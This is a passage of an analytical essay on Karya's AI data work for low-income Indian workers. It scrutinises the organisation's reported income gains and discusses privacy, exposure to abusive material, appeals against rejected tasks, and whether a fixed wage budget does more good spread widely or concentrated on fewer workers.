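According to Karya, its work raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8 per cent in the financial year 2025–26, and women's by 35 per cent. Karya based the starting incomes on surveys in which workers reported their own earnings. Few workers are likely to have payslips, so there may have been no better source.

A percentage is an odd measure for this group, because 72 per cent of Karya's workers previously had no income of their own, and nobody can calculate a percentage rise from zero. Karya doesn't explain how it counted these workers, so a rise of 25.8 per cent could mean very different sums. Suppose that 72 out of 100 workers had earned nothing and the other 28 had each earned $350 a year, about as much as 90 days of field labour. If Karya divided its total payments by the group's total previous income, the rise would average only $25 across all 100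 workers. If it averaged the increases of those who already had an income, the rise would mean about $90 for each of them.

It is also unclear who counts as a worker. Karya has signed up more than 200,000 people, but its figure for the top 1 per cent covers only those who earned something during the year. If the average also covers only those people, it leaves out everyone who joined but got no work.

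Workers may also have reported their earnings inaccurately. Income from odd jobs is hard to remember, and applicants have a reason to understate their income because Karya's partners give access codes to people who earn little. An understated starting income would make any later gain look larger.

The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. If Karya added its payments to each worker's old income, it ignored any earnings she gave up to do the tasks, such as 350 rupees for a day in the fields. This is probably a small problem for women who had no other paid work. If Karya instead surveyed workers again a year later, some of the rise in income would have happened anyway as students finished college and found jobs.

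Karya could solve both problems fairly cheaply. It has more willing workers than tasks, so it already has to decide who gets work. If it chose some workers by lottery, it could compare their incomes a year later with those of people still waiting.

The top 1 per cent of Karya's workers had an average income gain of "3.6x", which could mean that their income rose to 3.6 times its old level or by 3.6 times that level. If Karya averaged individual percentages, these workers explain little of the overall average, since even a 360 per cent gain for one worker in a hundred adds only 3.6 percentage points. Women make up 57 per cent of top earners and about 58 per cent of all workers, so they seem about as likely as men to be among the top earners.

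The workers Karya chose to feature all earned many times the average, and their cases show what larger sums can do. Darshan Sachin Tambat, the chemistry student who evaluates chatbot answers, earned $535 in about two years, or $22 a month. He paid his semester fees and replaced his phone with one that had four times as much memory. Pooja Rajat Vanjire, the pharmacist, earned $722, which helped support her family when her husband lost his job. Binita Bhuyan, who checks data in Assam, had earned $1,500. She told Karya for its 2025 report that earning this way was easier in some respects but took "effort and time".

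### Irregular work, shared phones and privacy

Workers can't plan around irregular income, however high the hourly rate. Nasla, a mother in Kerala who had earned $333, told Karya that if she ran the organisation for a day, she would create more work for housewives who can't go out. Karya and several partners have been building Samudaye, a government-backed platform where public bodies and other organisations could offer tasks directly to workers. The plan includes published wages and living-wage benchmarks, and a launch in June 2026. The platform could bring more work, but a pay benchmark doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum number of hours.

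Families often share phones. In the West Bengal trial, 27 per cent of the women did not have a smartphone to themselves. A woman who borrows her husband's phone may only be able to work in the evening, and he can see the app's messages and perhaps her earnings. In interviews before the Bihar trial, Moore and colleagues found that few people objected in principle to women working, but some feared that using the internet could threaten a woman's safety and "purity", and with them her family's honour. Phone work spares women the journey to an office, but it doesn't remove this objection.

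Many villagers have good reason to distrust an app that offers easy money. Kanakaraj S., a student in Karnataka, told TIME that people in his village had lost a lot of money to scams, and he first assumed Karya was another one. Recruiting through a local nonprofit that people already know probably builds more trust than any message in the app.

Recording speech at home also creates a privacy problem. A recording made in a small house can pick up a family argument or a phone call, and the worker's relatives, unlike her, haven't agreed to let strangers hear them. In the West Bengal trial, checkers listened to the recordings and noted whether they could hear children. As part of the experiment, women whose job didn't allow them to look after children while working lost the payment for any recording with a child's voice in it.

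A worker who thinks a checker has made a mistake needs a way to appeal. Karya's code of conduct includes a complaints process, and Karya says in its 2025 report that it has begun using the code to improve its operations. The report gives no figures for complaints, rejected tasks or successful appeals. Workers completed 23 million tasks that year, so if checkers wrongly rejected just 1 per cent, they made 230,000 mistakes. Most of these would have cost a worker only a few rupees each, too little to bother complaining about. To catch more of them, Karya could have a second person check a random sample of rejected tasks, and pay workers for any that the first checker got wrong.

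### Abusive material

People who test how a chatbot responds to abuse have to read the abuse. Many of Sama's workers reported trauma, and one worker on its content moderation project for Facebook told TIME that he was fired after campaigning for better conditions. WageIndicator's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026), an announcement for a debate on data workers' pay, lists a lack of psychological support among the workers' common problems.

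Workers who read disturbing material, such as descriptions of sexual violence, should earn more than those who compare answers about crops, but high pay alone doesn't make the work acceptable. It can even make the work harder to refuse. A villager who turns down $5 an hour for this work gives up several times what she could earn elsewhere, while a worker in California could find another job at that rate or better.

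Working at home adds other risks. A woman who shares her phone has to keep the material away from her children, and she may not be able to tell her family why she is upset. If the task requires a spoken reason, as many of Karya's evaluation tasks do, she has to say what is obscene about an answer where her in-laws may hear. In an office, she could at least close the door, talk to colleagues who do the same work, and leave the material there when she goes home.

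Karya has refused content moderation contracts, and *PARIKSHA* excluded human evaluators from its toxicity tests. These choices protect workers, but automatic tests may miss a caste insult or a veiled threat that a local speaker would recognise. If a buyer needs people for this work, it should tell them what they will see before they accept and let them stop without losing access to other tasks. It should also limit their daily exposure and pay for counselling and the time they spend in it.

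Milder material is harder to avoid. By mid-2025, about 20,000 low-income women had helped Karya identify gender bias in six Indian languages, which presumably meant reading a lot of sexist text. Few people would object to this work if the women knew what to expect, and they may be the best judges of what is sexist.

### Many people or enough money?

An organisation with a fixed budget has to choose between giving many people a little work and giving fewer people a lot. Suppose it has $1 million a year for wages and pays $5 an hour, enough for 200,000 hours of work. It could give 40,000 people five hours each, 4,000 people 50 hours, or 556 people 360 hours. The last group would each earn $1,800 a year, about what a rural family needs according to the government committee's 2019 estimate, adjusted for inflation.

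The strongest reason to spread the money widely is that a dollar usually helps someone more when she has less. Economists often represent this with a logarithm:

> benefit to one worker = ln((previous income + pay) ÷ previous income)

For someone who previously had $500 a year, $1,800 is 72 times as much money as $25 but only about 31 times as beneficial by this formula. The table multiplies the benefit to each worker by the number of workers. The last column assumes that $5 of the same budget goes to recruiting and training each person.

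| People | Pay each | Total benefit | Total benefit after recruitment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $25 | 1,950 | 1,570 |
| 4,000 | $250 | 1,620 | 1,600 |
| 556 | $1,800 | 850 | 850 |

The widest plan does more than twice as much good as the narrowest without recruitment costs. When recruitment costs are included, the middle plan does slightly better than the widest, because spending $5 to recruit someone who will earn $20 is wasteful. The totals have no natural unit and are useful only for comparing the plans.

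Spreading the work among more people also seems fairer when thousands are equally poor, and it leaves fewer families dependent on AI companies. If the buyer replaces the workers with an AI model, a household that relies on $1,800 a year from evaluation work is in trouble, while one that earned $25 loses little.

The case for giving more work to fewer people is that small sums may not add up the way the formula assumes. Someone who owes a moneylender $300 at high interest may pay off the debt with $1,800, but $25 may cover only a few weeks' interest. A family is also more likely to rearrange its childcare for a year of regular work than for one afternoon. In Nairobi, access to steady jobs raised earnings for years. The West Bengal trial found smaller changes after a month of work, and neither trial tested as little as five hours of work.

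Concentrating the work also lets people get better at it and move on to harder, better-paid tasks, as Karya's top earners did. But if local nonprofits choose the 556 people, relatives and favourites may get places, and if Karya picks the most accurate workers, educated people will probably do best. A lottery among everyone who can do the task would be fairer, though it would disappoint almost everyone who applied.

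How many people should share the work depends partly on the kind of work, since speech datasets need many voices and evaluation needs fewer, more practised people. An organisation that does both could use short recording projects to find people who want more work and train some of them as evaluators. It should tell new workers how many hours most people get in a year, so that they don't turn down other jobs while waiting for tasks that may never come.
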